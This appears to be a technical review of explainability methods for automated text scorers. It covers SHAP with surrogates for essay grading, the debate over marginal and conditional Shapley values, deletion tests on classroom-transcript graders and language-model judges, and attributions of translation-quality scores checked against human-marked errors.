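We can avoid broken text by describing each response with a row of numbers, such as its average sentence length, and explaining the grade through those numbers. The grader reads text and cannot score a row of numbers, so a second model must predict the grade from the row. This model is called a global surrogate because it imitates the grader over a whole set of responses, whereas LIME's surrogate imitates it only near one response. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) used a global surrogate to explain the scores of essays written by schoolchildren, not by language models. Many of the study's features overlap, so it is useful for seeing what happens when SHAP removes one feature and leaves its near-copies in place.

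### Four ways to imitate a scoring model

The study covers three writing prompts from Grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses to each. People had marked every response on two traits, Expression (ideas, organisation and style) and Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). Hemenway and Wolfe trained six scoring models, one for each combination of prompt and trait, starting from the small language model DeBERTa-v3-base. The models agreed well with the human marks, with quadratic weighted kappa between about .78 and .89. This measure penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

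They then computed 61 features of each response. Some are measured directly from the text, such as average word length or the share of distinct words. Others combine simpler features with a fixed formula. "Response completeness" rises with the number of sentences up to five, then stays at 1. "Evidence strength" combines completeness with the density of references to the source text, and "cohesion strength" combines the word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences.

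Hemenway and Wolfe tried four ways of predicting DeBERTa's scores from these features. Three of them condensed the features into a few summary scores and fitted a linear regression. The fourth gave all 61 features to a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. They measured how closely each surrogate followed DeBERTa by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the surrogate}}{\text{variance of DeBERTa's scores}}$$

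The error for each response is the gap between the surrogate's prediction and DeBERTa's score. A surrogate that matches every DeBERTa score has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average score has an R² of 0.

| Surrogate | R² over the six models |
|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen by theory | .33–.57 |
| Clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 |
| Factors from a factor analysis | .43–.86 |
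| Random forest on all 61 features | .81–.95 |

The forest did best for every scoring model, even though its test was harder. It was tested on the 20% of responses held out of training, while the other surrogates were tested on the responses they were fitted to.

SHAP explains the surrogate, so it makes sense to check the surrogate's fidelity to DeBERTa's scores first. The theory-based groups are the easiest to read, but in the worst case they missed two thirds of the variation in those scores, and ranking the groups would have revealed little about how DeBERTa marks. Fidelity is also separate from accuracy, because a surrogate that reproduces all of DeBERTa's scores, including the mistaken ones, has perfect fidelity.

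### Cohesion ahead of grammar

Hemenway and Wolfe applied SHAP to the forests' predictions for the held-out responses. They measured each feature's importance by its average absolute Shapley value. Cohesion strength ranked first in all six forests, and response completeness was always near the top.

The 20 most important features for Expression and the 20 for Conventions had 17, 15 and 18 features in common on the three prompts, or 85%, 75% and 90%. This overlap is large, since two random lists of 20 from 61 features would share about a third. The traits differed more in how much weight the shared features had than in which features made the lists. Vocabulary and analysis counted for relatively more in Expression, and clause length, readability and sentence control for relatively more in Conventions. Some overlap was expected because both traits were scored on the same essays, and a student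 who develops an answer well probably also makes fewer mistakes.

The comparison with the scoring rubric gave a more surprising result. One researcher had decided beforehand which features represented which parts of each rubric. For the set T of the 15 most important features, with importances $I_j$, the correspondence is the share of importance that belongs to the subset M of features with a place in the rubric:

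$$A=\frac{\sum_{j\in M}I_j}{\sum_{j\in T}I_j}$$

The result was 90–95% for Expression but only 12–18% for Conventions. A model meant to grade grammar appeared to give higher scores to long, cohesive answers.

Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible reasons and say their data cannot distinguish between them. DeBERTa may really respond to cohesion and completeness when it scores Conventions, the researcher's list may omit relevant features, or the features may measure grammar badly. The third reason is plausible because the punctuation feature looks for things like repeated full stops and spaces before punctuation marks, and the grammar feature checks only selected patterns of subject–verb agreement.

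The percentages also depend heavily on how the researcher classified cohesion strength, the top feature. It fits the Expression rubric, which covers organisation, but doesn't clearly belong with grammar, usage and sentence complexity. If it accounted for 60% of the importance in both forests, classifying it that way would by itself make the two percentages differ by 60 points.

### Why close agreement on real essays is not enough

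The R² values compare the forest with DeBERTa on real essays, but calculating SHAP values also requires the forest's output when some features are absent. Hemenway and Wolfe used TreeExplainer, the SHAP library's routine for tree models, with its "interventional" setting and a background sample of up to 500 training responses. This setting keeps some of an essay's feature values, takes the rest from a background response, and averages the forest's output over the background sample.

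Many of the mixed rows describe essays that could not exist. For example, the features include average word length and a variable labelled "average word frequency", which the code calculates as the inverse of mean word length plus one. If a mixed row takes one of these values from the essay and the other from a background response, one column may imply an average word length of four letters and the other six.

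If we add the features one at a time in random order, on average a third of the resulting rows keep one member of any given pair and replace the other. For a composite feature and the two features it is calculated from, half of the rows keep some of the three and replace the rest. Since the 61 features include many such composites, very few mixed rows can describe an essay that someone could write.

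Fidelity cannot be checked on these impossible rows because DeBERTa has no text to score. Masking words avoids this problem, since the grader can still score the masked text. The forest does return a number for an impossible row, and that number always falls within the range of DeBERTa's training-essay scores because it is an average of them, but there is no essay to check it against.

As with masked text, two models can agree on real inputs and still have different Shapley values. Frye and colleagues note that if the features always satisfy an equation, it can be used to rewrite a model without changing its predictions on real data. They took a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and retrained it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, so a fidelity check on real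 people would barely have distinguished it from the original. But the importance of sex, computed with mixed rows, fell to zero.

A decision tree makes a similar choice whenever it splits the essays by word length. If both word-length columns use the same word count, a split on either one can divide the real essays identically. The software then picks one of the columns, and SHAP with mixed rows credits that column.

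### Two identical features

The "interventional" setting calculates marginal Shapley values. The main alternative is conditional Shapley values. Let x be the feature row of the essay, S the set of features we keep, $\bar S$ the features we remove, and X the row of a randomly chosen essay. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

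The marginal function fills in the missing features with values from random essays, regardless of the kept features' values, while the conditional function averages only over essays that match the kept features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree only when the features are independent.

The difference is clearest when two columns, A and B, are equal in every essay. Suppose both average 0 over all essays and equal 1 in the essay we want to explain, and the surrogate returns A and does not use B.

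| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing kept | 0 | 0 |
| Value with A kept | 1 | 1 |
| Value with B kept | 0 | 1 |
| Value with both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of B | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the row for B differs. If we keep B and draw A from random essays, the surrogate's average output is 0. If we average only over essays in which B is 1, A is also 1, and so is the output. With the conditional function, whichever column we add first raises the average output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half of the increase.

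Suppose a researcher lists A under the rubric but not B. With marginal values, rubric correspondence is 100% because the surrogate uses A. If the software had broken the tie the other way, it would be 0%. With conditional values, it is 50% in both cases. DeBERTa's scores are the same throughout. Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, but the Conventions figure of 12–18% could depend partly on similar arbitrary choices between correlated features.

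The values for A and B sum to 1 in both columns of the table, so the choice doesn't matter here if we report the pair as one item. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose grouping dependent features this way, mainly to make explanations easier to read.

### The case for marginal values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example, with binary columns, to argue that conditional Shapley values are a mistake. The model ignores B, so B should get a value of zero.

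They give a causal argument that starts by separating the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. Two features may be closely linked in the world, but changing the number entered for one doesn't change the other inputs. If we set the inputs in S by hand, the remaining inputs keep their usual distribution, and the expected output is exactly $v_{\text{marg}}(S)$. We need no theory of how the features affect one another in the world, because the only causal relation in question is between the program's inputs and its output.

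Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but used the marginal one in their software as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal function is the right one to use, and that Aas and colleagues made SHAP worse when they tried to improve on the approximation.

They also ran experiments in which marginal values came closer to the known answer, but these are weak evidence. For a linear model with coefficients $\alpha_j$, they took the correct attribution to be $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that this expression is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore assume that marginal values are correct, which is the point in dispute.

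*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) raises a different objection, about the axioms. Under Shapley's theorem, a unit that never changes the value function v must get zero credit, but a feature that never changes f need not. Column B never changes the surrogate's output, but it does change the conditional v, so giving it half the credit breaks no axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which value function to use. The paper reports the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where conditional values gave credit to the seven of ten features that had a coefficient of zero.

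They also show that conditional values can break down when data are sparse. Suppose an essay shares no exact feature value with any other essay. Keeping any one feature then leaves only that essay to average over, so the first feature added accounts for the whole difference between the essay's score and the average, and the others add nothing. Averaged over all the orders, every feature gets the same attribution whatever the model does. Many of the 61 writing features are averages and ratios with many possible values, so a naive calculation would come close to this. Averaging over similar essays instead of identical ones helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depend on how similar the essays must be, and they know of no clear way to decide.

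They also propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in every missing feature value from one chosen reference row, and prove that it is the only method to satisfy a longer list of axioms about the model itself. However, it still produces impossible essays, because mixing an essay with a single reference breaks the formulas between features just as mixing it with 500 does.

### The case for conditional values

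For Aas and colleagues, v(S) should represent the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average prediction conditional on those features. They warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a paper on software for conditional values, add that marginal values rely on implausible combinations of features that were absent from the training data, and that the model's output for these combinations has little practical relevance.

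*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also cites the argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This does not answer Janzing and colleagues, who ask what happens when someone sets an input. The rules for updating a belief after observing a feature do not cover that case.

Frye and colleagues make a stronger argument, that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional values show how well each feature predicts the outcome. They tested this with a random forest that used ten yes/no answers from a drug-use survey to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and used its accuracy as v(S). The resulting attributions agreed with the original forest's conditional values. Their income example also supports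 this, because the original and retrained networks had similar predictions and similar conditional values. *InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats the criticism that marginal values put too much weight on a model's algebraic form and too little on the statistics of the data.

Both sides appeal to fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees credit for a sensitive feature will wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Frye and colleagues worry that an auditor who sees zero will miss a model that gets the same information from other features. Both concerns are valid because the two kinds of values measure different things. Marginal values show whether the model uses a feature, and conditional values show whether its output varies with what the feature records.

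Chen and colleagues therefore choose between marginal and conditional Shapley values according to the explanation's purpose. Marginal values suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. In their test on loan data, changing the features ranked highest by marginal value lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those ranked highest by conditional value. For a biologist who wants to know which genes matter, regardless of which ones a particular model used, they prefer conditional values. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the researchers found more of the 40 with conditional values than with marginal values.

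The essay study is closer to the gene example. Janzing and colleagues' argument assumes that the features are inputs to the model we care about, but DeBERTa receives none of the 61 features. Marginal values are true to the forest, but the forest doesn't grade the essays, so it hardly matters which of two equivalent columns its trees used. Hemenway and Wolfe ask which characteristics of a response go with DeBERTa's scores, and conditional values seem the better choice for that question.

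If longer essays also tend to have better grammar, conditional Shapley values give grammar credit even when DeBERTa responds only to length. They might therefore raise the low figure for Conventions without showing that grammar affects DeBERTa's scores. To test whether it does, someone would have to correct the grammar in real essays without changing their length and have DeBERTa score them again.

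Conditional values also depend on which features are on the list. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. When they added the index to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the other features received less. A counterexample by Sundararajan and Najmi shows the same dependence, although they present it as a failure of linearity. They explain $y^2$ with only y on the list, x with only x, and the sum $y^2+x$ with both, and the attributions don't add up. They do add up if both features are on the list every time, when y gets 11.25 for $y^2$, 2 for x and 13.25 for the sum. Each extra composite of the same ingredients in the essay feature list would therefore reduce the credit given to the others.

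*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach, which sets features by intervention, as the marginal approach does, but also counts their indirect effects through other features. This would suit the composites well, because changing completeness changes evidence strength in Hemenway and Wolfe's formulas. No formula links essay length to grammar, so the user would have to assume what causes that link.

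### Estimating and reporting the values

Jullum and colleagues report that almost all the packages they reviewed compute only marginal values. TreeExplainer's "path-dependent" setting aims at conditional values, but they describe it as often severely biased, and Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the marginal ones. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore could not have settled the matter by changing that setting.

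Regression is a more promising way to estimate $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The conditional average is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so any good regression of the model's output on the features in S estimates it, using only real rows. For the essays, the regression could predict DeBERTa's own scores from each subset of features, which would avoid impossible essays. The method would then need the forest only for the full set of 61 features.

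The obstacle is the number of subsets, which is more than two quintillion for 61 features. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) reduce the computation needed for each regression by using TabPFN, a model pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial tables that can make predictions from a new table without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests and close to the best in the rest. But they used only small datasets, with eight features in the simulation, so that they could cover every subset. With 61 features, a user would have to sample subsets or combine the features into groups. Six groups have only 64 subsets, and if each composite feature is in the same group as the features it combines, no subset can separate them.

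Hemenway and Wolfe rank features by mean absolute SHAP but give no margin of error for the ranks. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the marginal form of this statistic, but they apply to the true relation between features and outcome, not to one fitted model. The proof assumes that mixing feature values from different rows produces only combinations that could occur in real data. A feature that is a fixed function of another violates this assumption, so the method would not apply to the 61 features without first removing the redundant ones.

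Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional Shapley values are the default. In 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues wrote that the marginal view had "proven dominant", while Olsen and Christensen wrote that conditional values had "become standard". Readers therefore cannot tell from the word SHAP alone which values a study computed. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to make authors state the assumptions behind their attributions. Hemenway and Wolfe state their setting and the size of their background sample. Without those details, readers could not tell that their rankings depend on combinations of feature values that no real essay could have.

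People who read explanations are unlikely to notice the problem. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight kinds of Shapley explanation to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases from areas such as fraud and credit, none involving graded text. No kind of explanation reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58%, while the estimate for marginal values was 11%, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants found explanations from a variant of the marginal method clearest. This variant draws every missing feature separately, which destroys all the links between them and makes the mixed rows even less realistic than those of the ordinary marginal method.

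## Classroom scores tested by deleting sentences

Hemenway and Wolfe could not check their attributions on DeBERTa itself, because DeBERTa cannot score a row of 61 numbers. When the units are sentences, researchers can check attributions by deleting the sentences with the largest ones, having the grader score what remains, and measuring how far the score moves. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran this test on automated scores for teaching. The graded texts are transcripts of human speech, not model outputs, but nine of the graders are judges.

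### Scores that stay near the average

In *The NCTE Transcripts*, Demszky and Hill (2022) published 1,660 transcripts of maths lessons in American elementary schools. Bueno and colleagues used 6,005 fifteen-minute segments from these transcripts, averaging roughly 1,600 words each, and kept 1,230 for testing. An expert observer had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for Quality of Feedback, which depends on things like whether the teacher probes a student's answer or clears up a misunderstanding.

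Besides using the judges, the researchers fine-tuned eight small language models, such as BERT and DeBERTa, on these ratings. Each model turns every sentence into an embedding (a list of numbers), takes a weighted average of the embeddings and converts it into a score. The judges are open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their prompt included one example segment for each score.

None of these graders is very accurate. Giving every segment the same score would produce a mean absolute error of 0.96 points, which is also the error of the best fine-tuned grader, DeBERTa V3 large. DeBERTa's squared error was 3% lower than that of the constant score, but four of the other seven fine-tuned graders did worse than the constant. All nine judges did worse than the constant on both measures, with mean absolute errors from 1.02 to 1.98 points.

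The fine-tuned graders' scores also varied less than the observers' ratings. Their standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.47, compared with 1.14 for the observers, and none of the eight graders ever gave a 1 or a 7. Bueno and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of extreme ratings, since 81% of ratings fall between 3 and 5. The same thing would happen if the text contained little information about the rating, because a grader trained to minimise squared error would then do best by staying near the average. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a score could give readers almost no information about what makes feedback good.

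### Ten deletions

SHAP treated each sentence embedding as a unit. A separate prompt asked the judges to name their ten most influential sentences. It included a score that a model had predicted but described it as an expert's rating. The judges were therefore justifying a score they had been given rather than reporting what had produced their own.

The researchers then deleted the ten sentences one by one, in order of rank, and had the grader score the segment after each deletion. They report the average change per deletion. If $x_i$ is the segment after i deletions, the intermediate scores cancel:

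$$\overline{\Delta}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big[f(x_{i-1})-f(x_i)\big]=\frac{f(x_0)-f(x_{10})}{10}$$

The next table gives the total fall in points, calculated by multiplying their averages by ten. It covers the six graders for which they also deleted random sentences, matched by length to the chosen ones. A negative number means the score rose.

| Grader | Chosen sentences | Random sentences | Standard deviation of scores | Chosen ÷ standard deviation |
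|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large (SHAP) | 0.329 | 0.082 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| ALBERT base (SHAP) | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| DeBERTa V3 large (SHAP) | 0.049 | −0.064 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 235B (own choice) | 0.388 | −0.036 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (own choice) | 0.174 | −0.076 | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Small (own choice) | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

The score from Qwen3 235B, a judge, fell by the most points. But a third of a point means more for a grader whose scores hardly vary, and relative to the standard deviation, the scores from BERT large and ALBERT base moved more than twice as far as those from any judge in the table. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the judges' choices. These figures alone can't establish that, because each kind of explanation was tested on a different kind of grader.

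The judges' rankings also seem to be in the wrong order. For BERT large, each deletion moved the score less than the one before, as it should if the ranking is right. For six of the nine judges, the tenth deletion moved the average score more than any other. For Qwen3 235B, that deletion accounted for 0.141 of the 0.388-point shift. Emptied transcripts may be part of the reason, because 17 test segments had no text left by the end. A fall of six points in each would add 0.083 to the average shift, which is more than Mistral Small's entire shift.

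The random deletions rule out the possibility that deleting any sentence lowers the score by a similar amount. But their average effect can understate how strongly the grader reacts, because increases and decreases in score cancel out. If random deletions raise half of the scores by a point and lower the other half by a point, the average change is zero, even though every deletion had a large effect. For DeBERTa V3 large, random deletions changed the average score more than deleting the sentences selected by SHAP did, and in the opposite direction.

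Averaging signed shifts can also hide correct explanations. Suppose a judge gives one segment a 6 because of a good question and another a 2 because of a curt dismissal. Deleting the question lowers the first score to 5, and deleting the dismissal raises the second to 3. Both explanations are correct, but the average shift is zero. Averaging absolute shifts would avoid both problems, provided it is done for chosen and random sentences.

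SHAP and the judges mostly chose different sentences. Their average Jaccard similarity (the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.085, or one or two shared sentences out of ten. In a segment of 100 sentences, two random lists of ten would share one on average. Among the examples that Bueno and colleagues print, SHAP alone chose "635." and a bare "Student:" label, while a judge chose "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." The fine-tuned graders may depend on such fragments, which would fit their poor accuracy, or the fragments may affect the scores only when someone deletes them.

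### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

Deleting one unit and recording the change in score is itself an attribution method, known as leave-one-out. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a deletion test measures how closely one attribution method resembles another. They compared three methods on a BERT classifier of film reviews, and the choice of test determined which came first. Leave-one-out came first when the test deleted words. A method that averages over generated replacements came first when the test used generated replacements, and a method that relies on padding tokens came first when the test replaced the unimportant words with padding tokens.

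Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, observe that leave-one-out must get a perfect score on a test that compares an explanation's ranking with the effects of single deletions, because it ranks by those same effects. On film reviews it scored 1.0 and SHAP 0.369. To avoid this circularity, they also gave reviews random labels and changed common words to match, such as "he" for one label and "she" for the other, so that a newly trained classifier had nothing else to learn from. Despite its perfect deletion score, leave-one-out was clearly worse than SHAP at finding the planted words. It placed 40% of them at the top of its ranking, compared with 65% for SHAP and 27% for a random ranking.

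Zhou and Shah nevertheless think deletion scores have some value. They searched for the rankings with the best combined sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and these beat LIME and SHAP. The rankings stayed competitive even after many words had randomly swapped places, whereas small random changes should have ruined the result if the search had merely found odd combinations of words that disrupt the classifier.

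In the fine-tuned classroom graders, SHAP and the deletion test alter the same weighted average. Let $a_i$ be the weight of sentence i and $s_i$ the score the grader would give that sentence alone. If the weights sum to 1, the segment's score is $f=\sum a_i s_i$. If the remaining weights keep their proportions, deleting sentence j lowers the score by

$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(s_j-f)$$

A sentence with a large weight and an unusual score of its own tends to get a large attribution and do well in the deletion test, whether it contains excellent feedback or only the word "Student:".

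The test is still somewhat informative, because SHAP's ranking could easily have failed it. The test removes at most ten sentences, which leaves the segment nearly complete, while SHAP derives its ranking partly from copies that lack most of the segment. The ranking did not fail for BERT large.

### Trying the explanation on a second grader

A deletion test on a different grader is harder to pass by accident. Suppose that the effect of deleting sentence i on graders A and B has three parts: the loss of its content ($c_i$), an artefact that affects both graders ($h_i$), and a quirk of the individual grader ($q_i$):

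$$d_i^A=c_i+h_i+q_i^A,\qquad d_i^B=c_i+h_i+q_i^B$$

If the parts are uncorrelated, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(d^A)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(q^A),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d^A,d^B)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(h)$$

An explanation that relies on A's quirks will score well on A but gain nothing on B. The artefact that A and B share still contributes to the covariance, so transfer cannot rule it out. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), a study of image classifiers, therefore goes too far when it treats high transfer as a sign that an explanation rests on truly discriminative features.

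Bueno and colleagues tested transfer in both directions with the six graders in the table. Deleting the judges' choices changed the fine-tuned graders' scores much less than deleting SHAP's choices did, and the scores often rose and fell as deletions continued. In the other direction, deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked first often changed a judge's score a lot, after which further deletions made little difference.

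This jump is the study's best evidence for SHAP, because the judges had no part in producing the ranking. Deletion alone probably doesn't explain it, since the same three judges' average scores moved by only 0.007 to 0.031 points when the sentence they had ranked first was deleted. The levelling off is odd, though, because if SHAP had found the feedback that judges reward, deleting the second and third sentences should also change their scores.

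The way the transcripts mark speakers could create an artefact that judges share. In the printed examples, some sentences begin with "Teacher:" and others have no label. Deleting the labelled sentence that opens a teacher's turn may make the rest of the turn read as if the previous speaker, perhaps a student, had said it. Any judge that reads the whole transcript might then lower its score, even if the deleted sentence was ordinary. Matching random sentences by length does not control for this.

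Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

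In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) directly measured how similarly language models respond to deletions. They had eleven models answer yes/no questions about a passage and removed one sentence of the prompt at a time. The effects in one model explained a median of 45% of the variance in another's. To see how much of this agreement was unrelated to content, they shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role, position and pair of answers. The agreement fell to 17.5%, which came from deletions of the question itself. For sentences of the passage, shuffling reduced the agreement from 40% to 1.7%.

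Most of the agreement on passage sentences therefore depends on the particular sentence. That is encouraging, but the agreement still partly reflects damage specific to deleting one sentence, such as removing a name that a later "she" refers to.

An explanation can be correct even if it transfers poorly. A judge and a fine-tuned grader may give high scores for different qualities, in which case a faithful explanation of the judge should fail on the other grader.

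### Separating lost content from damaged text

The easiest further control is to match the deletions more closely. For each chosen sentence, the researchers could delete another of the same length, from the same speaker and the same place in a turn, and keep the speaker label in both cases. They could also rewrite the chosen sentence without changing its meaning. If rewriting the sentence changes the score as much as deleting it does, the score depends on something other than the content.

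The fine-tuned graders could be retrained on segments with sentences missing. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) replaces one random patch in half of the training images, so that the model has seen missing patches in training, and then uses that same model to compare all attribution methods. A classroom version would resemble the Counterfactual Training of Hase and colleagues, with missing sentences instead of masked words. Keeping the original rating is reasonable when ten sentences are missing from a long segment, and much more reasonable than when half of an answer is missing. If deleting the sentences SHAP chose still changed the retrained grader's score more than deleting random ones, unfamiliarity with gaps would be a poor explanation for the difference.

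*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a different kind of retraining, which removes an explanation's highest-ranked units from every example in the dataset, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. This would be useless here because the classroom graders have almost no accuracy to lose. A retrained model can also learn from the pattern of removed units, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains.

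The classroom data allow a control that most graded texts do not. Experts labelled 2,348 exchanges between students and teachers for features such as whether the teacher took up the student's idea or asked a question that probed the student's thinking. Demszky and Hill found that automated versions of these labels correlate with several observation scores. A test could delete exchanges with strong feedback and, separately, exchanges without it that match in length and position, then compare the changes in score. Both deletions damage the conversation to a similar degree, so a larger fall for the first group would be evidence that the grader responds to feedback. If the falls were equal, SHAP might still be faithful to a grader that relies on something else. The matched deletions and rewrites would then have to establish whether that something is in the original transcript or appears only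 when sentences are missing.

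## Translation quality scores checked against marked errors

People who evaluate machine translation often score a translation and highlight the words that are wrong, whereas the observers who rated the maths lessons scored each segment without marking the sentences that led to the score. With the highlighted translations, researchers can compare an explanation of an automated score with the errors that people found.

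### The 2021 shared task

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, describe a competition that checked explanations of translation scores against marked errors. Each entry had to score translations without a human reference translation, then rate how much each word had lowered the score. Because word-level error labels are expensive, the organisers hoped that explaining the scores of a grader trained only on whole-sentence ratings would reveal the errors.

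The test set had 4,590 translations from Estonian and Romanian into English, Russian into German, and German into Chinese. Up to four annotators rated each translation on a slider. Unless they thought it perfect, they also highlighted the words that explained their rating. A word counted as an error if most annotators highlighted it. Agreement between annotators on the translated words, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.45 for Estonian to 0.67 for Romanian.

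One Romanian sentence about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians came out as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The majority marked "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". Suppose an explanation ranks "withdrawal" as most harmful, then "Austria", "August" and "in", followed by the other six words. The competition's three measures would score it as follows:

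- AUC is the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one correct word, in which the wrong word ranks higher. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and only "August" and "in" are the wrong way round, so the AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.
- Average precision takes the share of errors among the words down to each error's rank, then averages. Here it is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92.
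- Recall at top K looks only at the first K words, where K is the number of errors. Two of the first three are errors, so it is 0.67.

The organisers supplied two perturbation baselines. One applied LIME to TransQuest, a grader trained on human ratings. The other applied SHAP to XMoverScore, which compares the meanings of the source sentence and its translation and was not trained on ratings. The table gives the AUC on the translated words for both baselines and for two entries that used the grader's internals but no word-level labels.

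| Method | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (IST-Unbabel) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Word alignments (Gringham) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The winning team, NICT-Kyoto, reached between 0.85 and 0.95, but it had trained its system on artificial word-level labels.

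On Romanian, TransQuest's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ratings, the same as the scores from IST-Unbabel's grader, so a weak grader can't account for LIME's result there. SHAP was explaining a worse grader, XMoverScore, which had a correlation of 0.70 on Romanian and only 0.18 on German–Chinese and may have caused some of SHAP's errors. Access to a grader's internals didn't guarantee success. An ensemble that used gradients (how sensitive the score is to small changes in a word's internal representation) beat LIME by only 0.04 on Estonian and 0.05 on Romanian.

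### Deleting a wrong word does not correct it

LIME's AUC of 0.40 on Russian–German is worse than chance. In 60% of the pairs, it ranked the correct word as more harmful than the wrong one. Deletion can produce such a result even with a good grader, because it compares a word with a gap, while an annotator compares it with the right word. Let $f_{\text{right}}$, $f_{\text{wrong}}$ and $f_{\text{gap}}$ be the scores with the right word, the wrong word and nothing in the same place. The effect of the wrong word, as measured by deletion, is

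$$f_{\text{wrong}}-f_{\text{gap}}=(f_{\text{right}}-f_{\text{gap}})-(f_{\text{right}}-f_{\text{wrong}})$$

When a wrong word is deleted, its attribution is the score lost to the gap minus the score lost to the error. Suppose a translation scores 0.9 with the correct word, 0.6 with the wrong word and 0.5 with the word deleted. The wrong word gets a positive attribution of 0.1, even though the error lowered the score by 0.3. If deleting a correct "the" elsewhere lowers the score by only 0.02, "the" looks more harmful than the error. Deletion finds errors reliably only when the score lost to them is larger than the differences between words in the score lost to a gap. LIME and SHAP average many such comparisons, most of them in texts where other words are also deleted.

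In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) note that a word is a translation error only in the context of the source and the rest of the translation. They therefore expected attributions to a model's later internal layers, which combine this context, to work better than methods that change the input words. On three language pairs, LIME had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.55, and attention weights had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.76.

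These figures exaggerate LIME's disadvantage in two ways. The researchers tried every layer on development data and used the best one for the test, but LIME has no layers to choose from. LIME also did better when they trained the grader to predict how much of a translation an editor had changed. Its AUC on Estonian rose to 0.64, compared with 0.66 for gradients. The results therefore depended on what the grader learned to predict as well as on the explanation method.

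### Explanations of COMET

COMET is a widely used neural grader that compares a translation with its source and a human reference. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) explained the scores of COMET and a similar grader, UniTE, and compared the explanations with errors marked by experts. They used only methods that had already worked for graders without references, and did not include LIME or SHAP.

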